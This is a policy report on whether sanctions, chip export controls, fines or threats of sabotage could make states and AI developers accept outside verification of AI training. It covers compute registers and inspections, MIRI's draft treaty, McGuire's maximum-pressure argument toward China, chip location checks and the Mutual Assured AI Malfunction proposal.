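# Coercing states and AI developers to accept verification of AI training

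## What would be demanded, and what counts as coercion

AI systems such as the models behind ChatGPT acquire their abilities in training, when thousands of specialised chips process data for weeks or months. Training verification means that outsiders check what a developer or state says about this stage, such as how large a training run is, where it takes place or which safety conditions apply to it. Proposals for international agreements on AI safety have multiplied since 2023. Most would regulate training above a certain size, and someone would have to check compliance.

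Much of the writing on verifying AI training assumes that governments want an agreement and lack only a way to trust one another. It is a separate question whether sanctions, withheld chips, lost markets, fines, sabotage or attack could make an unwilling government or company let outsiders verify its AI training. No state appears to have accepted such verification under threat, so most of the evidence comes from analogies with nuclear inspection, export control and financial audit. How well those analogies fit depends a good deal on what the coercer demands.

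### What outsiders would ask for

Verification usually starts with compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which AI systems train and run. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, explains that checks focus on compute because large training runs need a great deal of it and data centres are physical and hard to hide. Chips can't be copied as data and algorithms can, so governments can count and withhold them. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips. The alternative would be to examine a finished model to determine its properties, but the Board judges present techniques inadequate for proving much to another party.

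A target that accepted verification would first declare the number, type and location of its chips and data centres. It would then let inspectors into those buildings to check the chips against the declaration. It would keep the code, data and logs from its training runs in a form that inspectors could test later, for example by rerunning part of a declared job to see whether the result matches. It might also install monitoring hardware, such as tamper-proof cameras, meters on the power and network cables or, eventually, reporting functions built into the chips.

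Finally, it would let evaluators see models during training as well as after release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) distinguishes audits in which the evaluator only queries the model, as an ordinary user would, from audits in which the evaluator can read the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and retrain it. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so some of the researchers the paper reviews would reserve the second kind of audit for public bodies with security clearances.

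Proposals agree fairly well on the core of this list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them measure by measure. Seven call for on-site inspectors and seven for a register of chip locations, while only four include verification functions on the chip and three include rerunning declared jobs. A coercer would therefore most likely demand conventional inspections, in which foreigners or officials visit the site and check its chips against a list.

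Some checks do not require acceptance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose consent they require. Five are "national technical means", which a state can use on its own: satellite and aerial sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Another three, inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, require the suspected state to grant access. The last two, location tracking and automatic reporting by the chips themselves, depend on rules for hardware makers.

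Coercion would mostly be needed for inspections. Satellites can photograph a state without its consent, but the images can reveal a large data centre and not which model its chips are training (a later section covers how small a site outsiders can find). Hardware methods could partly avoid the need for coercion. A government that controls the chip supply could require reporting functions in every chip it allows to be exported, and buyers would consent by buying. This would cover only future chips, and only targets that cannot make their own.

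*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist at the quality governance would need, including compute metering on the chip and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart are a little more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). They say that if governments made it a priority, minimal versions could arrive in months and more robust ones in a few years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for chip-based verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

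Remote and privacy-preserving checks would expose the least to a rival. While these checks remain immature, a coercer has to ask for physical access, which exposes more and gives the target better reasons to refuse.

### A demanding version and a mild one

The most detailed example of a strict demand comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group which holds that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. In November 2025 it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and monitor every run between 10^22 and 10^24. For further training of existing models, the ban starts at 10^23.

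These numbers are low. By the draft's figures, DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could already download in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than the ban would allow. The draft sets the limit this low because better algorithms extract more capability from the same compute each year.

The draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit follows from the draft's training thresholds. At a realistic but optimistic rate, sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the monitoring threshold, and about two years to reach 10^24, the prohibited scale. An owner of that many chips could therefore pass the monitoring threshold undetected, but would find it impractical to reach the prohibited scale.

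Under this draft, a government would have 120 days to locate every larger cluster on its territory, move the chips into declared facilities and hand over a register of their locations, quantities and serial numbers, which it would then update every 90 days. It would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chip. Before a monitored run could start, the developer would have to submit all of its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would each have to approve in writing. The coalition's technical body could ask for checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) and could order a pause. Up to 20 times a year, the coalition could call a challenge inspection of a suspected site in a given state, which would have 24 hours to grant access. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the chips would have to stay switched off.

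Scher and colleagues grant that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaking sensitive information and impose costs on industry, and that the political will for it does not exist. They allow lighter physical access at military and intelligence sites. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the compute thresholds at once for thirty days, after which the United States and China would have to approve the change. There are good technical reasons for this power, but it deserves more attention than it gets, because a third country that signed under pressure would be letting others later change how much is demanded of it.

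The least demanding proposals only require developers to announce large training runs. In the version the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer notifies its government or an international body before it trains a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the compute confirms the notification before it grants access. President Biden's 2023 executive order, no longer in force, required reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That threshold is a hundred times the one at which MIRI's proposal would ban training and ten thousand times the one at which its monitoring would begin. Other international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

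A developer's announcement alone is hardly verification, since outsiders still have only the developer's word. The compute provider can confirm the announcement, but only if the developer rents its compute. A company that trains in its own data centre has no outside provider to contradict it, so even the mild demand needs some inspection or metering to give a suspicious rival much assurance.

Governments may also not see the mild demand as mild. MIRI's plan has a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building and ends with the full treaty. A government that reads the plan could reasonably see the first declaration as a step toward that treaty, and refuse it for that reason.

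### Coercion, compellence, deterrence and denial

Coercion means changing what an actor chooses by threatening or imposing harm that it can avoid by complying. The vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) treats the capacity to hurt as a kind of bargaining power. Deterrence is coercion meant to keep an actor from doing something. Schelling coined the word compellence for coercion meant to make an actor do something new. He distinguished both from brute force, which gets its result whatever the other side decides. Denial is the broader term for taking away an actor's ability to act, with or without military force.

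A threat to sabotage any data centre that trains a superintelligent system is deterrence. So is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal under which rival states would threaten one another with such sabotage. A threat to cut off a country's chip supply unless it admits inspectors by March is compellence. Bombing the data centre is denial. Denial can end a training run, but it cannot produce verification, because the target has to cooperate by making honest declarations and giving inspectors access. Short of occupying the country, a coercer who wants inspections has to influence the target's decisions.

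Export controls, the limits governments set on selling chips and chipmaking tools abroad, can be either denial or coercion. They are denial if they stay in place whatever the target does, and they become coercion once the supplier says what would lift them. In MIRI's draft, the condition is membership. Transfers of AI chips to members carry a presumption of approval, and transfers to non-members carry a presumption of denial, so a country outside faces both a penalty for staying out and an inducement to join.

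Compellence is generally considered harder than deterrence, for reasons that Schelling set out and that apply fairly directly to AI. A deterred state complies by doing nothing and can say it never meant to act, whereas a compelled state has to do something that others can see. Admitting foreign inspectors to a national AI laboratory would be a highly visible concession, and the government's domestic opponents would know who asked for it.

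A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target has no reason to act today rather than next year. The deadline must also be long enough for the target to meet. MIRI's 120 days for moving chips may be too short, since consolidation could require new data-centre capacity, according to the draft's commentary.

The coercer also often has to start applying pressure and continue until the target gives way. Yielding under visible pressure looks like surrender, and the target has to believe that yielding will end the pressure. Schelling stressed that a threat needs a matching assurance, because a target that expects to suffer either way has no reason to comply. This assurance is harder to give in compellence. A demand to stay put has a clear limit, but a state told to open one data centre may suspect that it will be told to open more.

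These arguments rest on the structure of the situation, and the historical record could still contradict them. Whether a threat counts as deterrence also depends on the starting point. Once inspectors are inside, a threat meant to prevent their expulsion is deterrence, and the coercer gains its supposed advantages. Getting inspectors admitted would then be the difficult step, and keeping them there would be somewhat easier. Schelling was writing about states and military force. His definitions also fit chip embargoes and fines fairly well, but his intuitions about resolve and humiliation may apply less to a company's board of directors.

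### When a target would accept

The AI literature covers how to check compliance in more detail than what to do when somebody refuses. Wasil and colleagues leave enforcement strategies to future work. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish an agreement's rules, the institutions that penalise violations and the technical checks, but analyse only the checks. MIRI's draft does include escalating penalties, which begin with diplomacy and sanctions. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) come close to stating a general condition when they argue that agreements weaken the incentive for reckless development if violating them is worse for a party than complying.

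That condition leaves out what happens to a target after it complies. A slightly longer rule puts this back in. It is this report's own simplification, useful for keeping the arguments apart and not for predicting any government's behaviour. Let L be the loss the target suffers if the coercer punishes it, p the chance of punishment after refusal, and q the chance of punishment even after acceptance. Let B be any inducement, such as chips or market access, and D what acceptance itself costs the target. Refusing then has an expected cost of p × L. Accepting has an expected cost of q × L + D − B. The target accepts if accepting is cheaper, which rearranges to:

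(p − q) × L + B > D

Suppose the target would lose 100 if punished and 40 by accepting, there is no inducement, and the chance of punishment after refusal is 0.8. If the target thinks the chance of punishment after acceptance (q) is only 0.1, the left side is (0.8 − 0.1) × 100 = 70, which exceeds 40, so it accepts. If it thinks q is 0.6, the left side falls to 20 and it refuses. The tipping point is q = 0.4. The threat is equally large and credible in both cases, and only the target's belief about whether accepting would prevent punishment differs.

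By the same arithmetic, an inducement worth more than 20 would restore acceptance in the second case, as would a threatened loss of more than 200. A coercer with a poor reputation for keeping promises can therefore compensate by offering or threatening more. But if the target expects punishment to be as likely after acceptance as after refusal, p − q is zero and no threat has any effect, however large. If it expects acceptance to make punishment more likely, for instance because inspectors would learn where to aim an attack, a bigger threat makes refusal more attractive.

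The rule assumes that the loss is the same in both cases and that the target is indifferent to risk. It also omits a third option that real targets have, which is to accept and cheat. All the quantities are the target's estimates, which the coercer can only guess at. Later sections each examine one of these terms: how large a loss coercers can impose and on whom, whether they would notice a refusal and act on it, whether pressure ends after compliance, what inducements add, and how much targets value what they would give up.

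D in particular combines two different things, because accepting a rule is not the same as accepting checks on it. A government might agree not to train above 10^24 FLOP but refuse to let anyone count its chips, or it might open its data centres but refuse any limit on what it trains there. Accepting the rule means forgoing some AI capability, while accepting the checks means revealing information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as a data centre's location or capacity could give away other strategic information. Scher and colleagues note that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, so in that case negotiators narrowed the rule to suit the available checks.

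How much the target loses by accepting the rule depends on what it believes about AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the view they reject as a prisoner's dilemma between two states, in which racing alone is worth 4 to a state, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2, and holding back while the rival races 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Their own table lowers the value of racing alone to 3 and of a mutual race to 1, because they think racing is dangerous and may not bring domination. Racing alone is now no better than mutual restraint. (They attach weight only to the order of the numbers.) A government that believes the first table loses by giving up the race whatever its rival does, while one that believes the second loses nothing if its rival also holds back, which mutual checks would let it confirm. Two-way inspection therefore gives the target assurance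 about its rival that one-way inspection does not, and a coercer who demands access without offering any makes D larger than it needs to be.

Nearly every term of the demand depends on whether the target is a state or a company. No authority stands above a state, and its government's fears include exposing military secrets and losing standing at home. Regulators and courts can fine a company, bar it from a market or withdraw its permission to operate. Resident inspectors can also be an ordinary condition of business for a company, as in the US, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two in every commercial nuclear power plant. Companies worry more about trade secrets, delay and competitors who escape the same treatment.

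The two targets are connected, though, because MIRI's draft binds states, and each state must then bind the companies on its territory. A frontier developer (a company that trains AI systems at or near the most capable level of the day) may be willing to admit foreign inspectors when its government forbids it. An unwilling developer may rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction and train there. Pressure on a developer is simplest when it comes from its own government. A foreign coercer has to press that government, or threaten to cut off chips and customers that the company cannot find at home.

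## The case for economic pressure on a rival state

Most arguments for economic pressure concern China, the United States' nearest rival in AI and still a heavy user of American chips. Washington has been tightening its export controls on those chips since October 2022. The controls aim to slow Chinese AI development. Whether they could also get China to accept binding limits and checks is a separate question.

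### McGuire's argument for maximum pressure

Chris McGuire argues that they could in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an essay he wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations ahead of President Trump's 2026 summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing. McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia.

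The US and Chinese governments would both like to keep terrorists from building a biological weapon with an AI model, but McGuire thinks Chinese leaders worry far more about falling further behind the United States. He puts China eight months behind and says Beijing expects to close the gap. A government that expects to catch up has little reason to sign limits that would keep it behind.

McGuire's evidence comes partly from the one official dialogue on AI safety, in 2024, to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He adds that China has long refused substantive arms control with Washington, and that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. This is reasonable evidence that Beijing did not come to discuss safety. But the complaints also suggest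 that China would give something up to have the controls lifted, which matters for a version of the argument that McGuire does not consider.

McGuire's remedy is to make catching up look hopeless. Chinese firms can still buy some American chips, rent others through the cloud, smuggle them through third countries or have chips made with American technology. McGuire estimates that if Washington closed these routes, its lead could grow to eighteen or twenty-four months. He argues that a China that far behind would see American AI as a profound threat to its security and so welcome negotiations that put even modest limits on the United States. China would also be more likely to comply with an agreement, because it would expect Washington to use its better models to detect and punish cheating.

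The effect of economic pressure depends largely on whether China can replace what it loses. McGuire says China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms this year. The independent figures that bear on this cover installed capacity, which includes years of imports, rather than production. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 percent, nearly a fifth of the US amount. If both estimates are right, most of China's capacity came from abroad. That supports McGuire's claim of dependence, but it also means China already has a fair stock of chips for further training. The same article puts China's average lag since 2023 at about seven months, close to McGuire's figure of eight.

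McGuire's forecast of a wider lead is harder to check, and the lead can grow by at most one month per month. Even if Chinese progress stopped the day the controls tightened, the gap would take ten months to reach eighteen months and sixteen to reach twenty-four. If Chinese laboratories kept moving at half the American pace, those times would double to twenty and thirty-two months. McGuire says that models double in capability every four months, so several doublings would pass before the pressure became as strong as he expects.

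McGuire considers two alternatives to his plan. Washington could loosen the controls, let China catch up and hope that it honours an agreement, or it could leave policy alone and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. He rejects both as gambles, the first on Chinese goodwill and the second on a disaster. But his own history supports the idea that a crisis would produce an agreement. By his account, nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing until the Cuban crisis, and then produced two agreements within nine months. He offers no comparable case in which a widening lead brought the weaker side to sign an agreement.

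His version of loosening chip controls is also worse than it has to be, because the United States supplies the chips and can only hope to get something in return. It could ask for inspections before selling them.

### Pressure without an offer

McGuire wants any dialogue with China to cover only safety, not export controls. China would then face the controls whether or not it accepted checks, so they are denial in the sense given earlier, and McGuire's plan is not really compellence.

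Denial could still work, because it can change what an agreement is worth to the target. Suppose Beijing values winning the AI race at 100 and gives itself a 40 percent chance. An agreement that ended the race would require it to give up an expected value of 40. If it values limits on the United States at only 15, it refuses. But suppose the American lead grows until Beijing's chance of winning falls to 10 percent, and its fear of American AI doubles the value of those limits to 30. Beijing would then give up 10 and gain 30, so it accepts, even though nobody has offered to lift any controls. The numbers are only illustrative, but this change in bargaining power seems to be the mechanism McGuire has in mind.

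One part of his plan, reprisal for cheating, is a deterrent threat because China would face it only if it cheated. The threat would apply only after an agreement exists.

There is a good reason to keep the controls out of the talks. If China wants an agreement because of the lead, selling chips to get one would shrink the lead and weaken China's reason to comply. McGuire also believes that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to obtain technology, and an offer of chips would reward it for doing so.

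The harder difficulty, to my mind the hardest for this plan, is on the American side.

A government two years ahead in AI has less reason to accept limits on its own laboratories, and China would want those limits in any deal. McGuire concedes that China would have little leverage in such a negotiation, but he does not explain why the United States would still sign an agreement.

His plan also does not include inspections. He thinks no agreement with China can be verified at present, and he relies on superior American models to catch violations later. He does not describe what access to Chinese data centres those models would need. A much weaker China might want limits on both sides and still fear inspectors who report to a stronger rival.

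Events since the essay have tested it only weakly, because Washington has not applied maximum pressure. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments nonetheless agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI. At their November meeting, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. It goes further than McGuire expected, since he thought the two countries would probably accept such a rule only for nuclear weapons. But it is an oral understanding without any checks, and his prediction that China will not accept binding checks still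 stands.

Under a truly conditional version, Washington would tell Beijing in advance which checks it must accept to buy which chips. China might, for example, import a fixed number each year for as long as inspectors could visit the data centres and count them. Whether shipments continued would then depend on China, and the chips would be an inducement to accept inspection. This would work only if Beijing believed that Washington would keep selling. McGuire would probably object that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other's nuclear weapons programmes. The objection has force because every chip sold under this arrangement would add to Chinese capability.

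### Selling chips only to buyers who accept checks

Governments can apply the same condition to individual buyers, without a treaty. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that otherwise broad US restrictions push customers towards Chinese chips, while generous approvals let smugglers divert American ones. If buyers had to agree to checks proving where their chips were before they could buy them, the US government could approve more sales at less risk.

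Several such checks could be in place within about a year, according to Bruna Avellar's 2026 report *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. She groups the checks by what they establish: where a chip is, who has acquired it, and whether the buyer uses it for a permitted purpose.

The most reliable way to check a chip's location is to send an inspector. This takes a lot of labour, so Avellar would reserve it for high-risk exports. A video tour directed by an auditor is cheaper, but a dishonest owner could stage it or feed the auditor AI-generated images. A third method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server at a known place, with a reply that proves the chip's identity. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second shows that the chip is no more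 than 150 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area. Avellar suggests using delay checks routinely and sending inspectors when something looks wrong, though delay checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

Engineers have already demonstrated delay checks on Nvidia's H100 (Dorsey, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, 2026). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best (reported in Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). That is usually enough to show which country a chip is in, but an inspector would still have to find the building.

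Avellar's other checks rely on documents. Before a sale, exporters would search corporate filings for hidden owners and compare the buyer's declared use with its known line of business. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces US export controls, has too few staff to do all this itself. Avellar therefore proposes that exporters or accredited private auditors share the work, but no accreditation system exists yet. She also suggests that governments could later use the same methods to monitor international agreements on AI, so export enforcement would serve as a trial.

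### What Washington requires so far

The Chip Security Act would require location checks under American law. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had cleared it for inclusion in the final version of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

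The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The November draft would let companies comply through facility inspections, their own attestations, or signals from the chips. These options differ greatly in strength, since a chip's signal is harder to fake than a company's attestation.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress'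 Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that built-in location checks could give attackers a way into the systems that use the chips. Foreign buyers who share this fear would weigh that risk when deciding whether to accept the checks.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a condition for foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They will have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports each chip's identity and location, and Nvidia will inspect some sites after delivery. Nvidia has not given a start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it has not disclosed any penalties for refusal. The announcement came days before senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about smuggling, so pressure at home probably contributed.

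US licence terms already require some disclosure. Under a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the centre will not supply this information, the exporter is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

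Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is compellence in the strict sense, but its targets are companies that run data centres, many of them in third countries, and the Chinese government does not have to accept anything.

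American policy toward China itself is closer to denial. Under a January rule, BIS considers sales of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case if the applicant meets certain conditions (Federal Register, 2026), but Nvidia has since stopped those sales. The AI Overwatch Act, which is attached to the same defence bill, would bar the more advanced Blackwell generation from China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. Neither measure offers Beijing chips in return for training verification. The United States asks for checks mainly from buyers in other countries, to keep chips from reaching China.

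### What the checks leave out

A location check shows that a chip is where its owner says it is. This is useful because most proposals for training verification start with a register of chips, and a buyer who accepts the check has accepted part of what a treaty would demand. But the check does not show who is using the chip, who may be a customer on another continent, or what that customer is training. Even Avellar's checks on use compare a declaration with company records and do not examine the computation.

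The November rule's threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses for chips, equals roughly 760 H100s. At the rate assumed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, that many chips would take about two weeks to reach 10^24 FLOP, the scale at which the draft would prohibit training. A Chinese company could rent slightly fewer chips from a foreign data centre, without needing a licence under this control, and carry out such a run while every chip stayed at its declared location.

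To close that gap, a seller would have to add conditions about use, such as access to training logs or the right to rerun part of a job. It would also need leverage over the buyer after delivery, which the Chip Security Act would not provide. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year, under which an advanced chip would have to verify its licence before going online. A supplier could then keep up the pressure after a single sale by renewing licences only while inspectors had access. This would also give buyers a strong reason to look for other suppliers.

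### Sanctions over copied models

Another proposal would penalise Chinese laboratories for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. This can transfer some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The Just Security article acknowledges that it is difficult to measure from outside how much the companies gained.

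The article proposes raising the pressure in three phases. First, the Commerce Department would place the three companies on its Entity List. Exporters would then need licences to supply them, which the department would refuse by default. Next, an executive order would bar American cloud providers from renting them compute for training and allow sanctions on the individuals involved. If the companies still did not stop, the president would bar Americans from all dealings with them and threaten foreign firms that helped them.

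Unlike McGuire's plan, this one would set conditions for easing the pressure at each step, such as "verifiable commitments" to stop the copying and dismantle the fraudulent accounts. The article warns that going straight to the harshest sanctions would give up leverage and risk retaliation, most worryingly Chinese limits on critical minerals.

The demand is much narrower than training verification, and American companies could check compliance with part of it from home by watching for fraudulent accounts. But they could not see whether a laboratory was still training on answers it had collected earlier or obtained through an intermediary. Checking that would require examining the laboratory's training data and logs, which are among the records a verification treaty would open to inspection. The article does not make this argument, but a sanctioned company that wanted to clear its name might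 have a reason to offer such an audit, if Beijing allowed it.

Evasion would weaken the threat. Chinese technology companies have set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of earlier Entity List decisions. BIS wrote a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but Washington suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. The two governments are evidently willing to negotiate over export controls, although McGuire would keep such controls out of talks on AI safety.

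## The case for threatening sabotage or attack

A credible threat to wreck a data centre would put pressure on its owner much sooner than bargaining over export controls, which can take years. The best-known proposal for such threats began with the fear that one state could use AI to dominate all the others. It added inspections to help governments avoid attacking the wrong site.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

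Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. They ask what other states would do if one state seemed about to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

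If the leading state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger. If it kept control, it might invent weapons that defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents, and then dictate terms. A rival would lose in either case, so Hendrycks and his co-authors expect it to act first.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved, as the most dangerous step. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and a lead of a few months could become impossible to close.

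Hendrycks and his co-authors also think states can already stop such a project. The data centres that train the most capable models are large and hard to defend. Burying one would take three to five times as long as a normal build and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still sabotage it during construction. They therefore present MAIM both as a description of the present situation and as a policy for keeping it stable.

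The policy includes an escalation ladder, which rivals would discuss in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. It begins with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattack and physical attack on data centres to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They still recommend placing data centres far from cities, and they want states to agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences and so stay vulnerable to each other.

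Hendrycks and colleagues write mostly about deterrence and devote only a few sentences to using threats to compel inspection. They argue that the threat of attack gives states leverage to demand inspections, so that states need not rely on espionage alone to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary customer service. The owner of an ordinary data centre would allow inspection to avoid losing the facility. They suggest that an AI inspector could eventually read the code on site and report only whether the facility was building forbidden models, which would protect the owner's secrets.

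This arrangement has an advantage over an embargo, which the target has to trust the supplier to lift. Under MAIM, the inspectors' report removes the reason to attack, so inspection lowers q, the chance of punishment after acceptance, without anyone having to promise anything.

But it lowers q only for a state with nothing alarming to show. A government running a recursion would invite an attack by revealing it, so the threat should work best on the states whose AI projects are least alarming. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to this kind of worry that a state would confirm its hostile intentions if it fortified its projects and rejected transparency. But a government might also refuse because the same building holds military secrets, or because it expects the inspectors to steal its models.

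### A coalition against a holdout

MIRI's draft treaty includes a similar threat, mainly against countries that stay outside its coalition. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to get nearly every other state to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions on those that are reluctant.

A member government that suspects another member of a violation notifies it, and the suspected government has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can take the matter to the Executive Council, on which the United States and China sit, and ask for a challenge inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, demand that the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

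Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member may take them against members or non-members if there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to start. Except in emergencies, the draft requires milder steps first: trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

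The draft addresses coercive assurance more fully than MAIM does. An attacker must state publicly which activities it is targeting and what would make it stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, or once the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips. The draft forbids using an attack as a pretext for regime change or for taking territory. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise a member that attacked without need. A holdout would at least know how to end the pressure, which Schelling thought was necessary for a compellent threat.

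These rules bind the two leading powers much less than they bind everyone else. A challenge inspection needs consensus on the Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would also help to review its own attacks. If the two suspected each other, they would rely on their own intelligence services and on the right of any member to act alone, which is close to MAIM. Members also promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, but a state that was bombed after refusing to join would not have made that promise.

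Scher and colleagues write that treaties often leave threats of sabotage or attack unspoken, but that their draft states them because the agreement depends on them. A government might sincerely believe that superintelligence would be good for it, and the draft's warnings about extinction would not restrain that government. The precedents they cite include sanctions, sabotage and air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. They acknowledge that these precedents show only that governments can take such measures, not that the measures work.

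### What would trigger an attack

A nuclear attack is an obvious trigger for retaliation, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a "salami slicing" problem, because a state could approach superintelligence through a series of advances, none of which would seem worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line, the intelligence recursion, and that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

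The grid example is fair for deterrence, because a state that fears a vague line can stay well back from it. It is less helpful for compellence, because a government that wants to comply with a demand for inspection has to know which buildings to open, to whom and by what date. MIRI's draft specifies these details, but *Superintelligence Strategy* and the later reply do not. The recursion line is also less clear than it sounds. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. Research could shift gradually from assisted to fully autonomous, with no particular day on which it crossed the line.

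A clear line would still be useless if rivals could not tell who had crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways a state could misjudge a rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for an attempt to build superintelligence, and start a needless conflict. Or they might watch the chips closely and miss a new algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because its developers had needed much less infrastructure than their American competitors.

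The article adds that research is spread over many laboratories, at least a dozen in the United States, and that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. A spy who can see how far a rival has got can often steal the work as well. A government that knows this will hide more, and may spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

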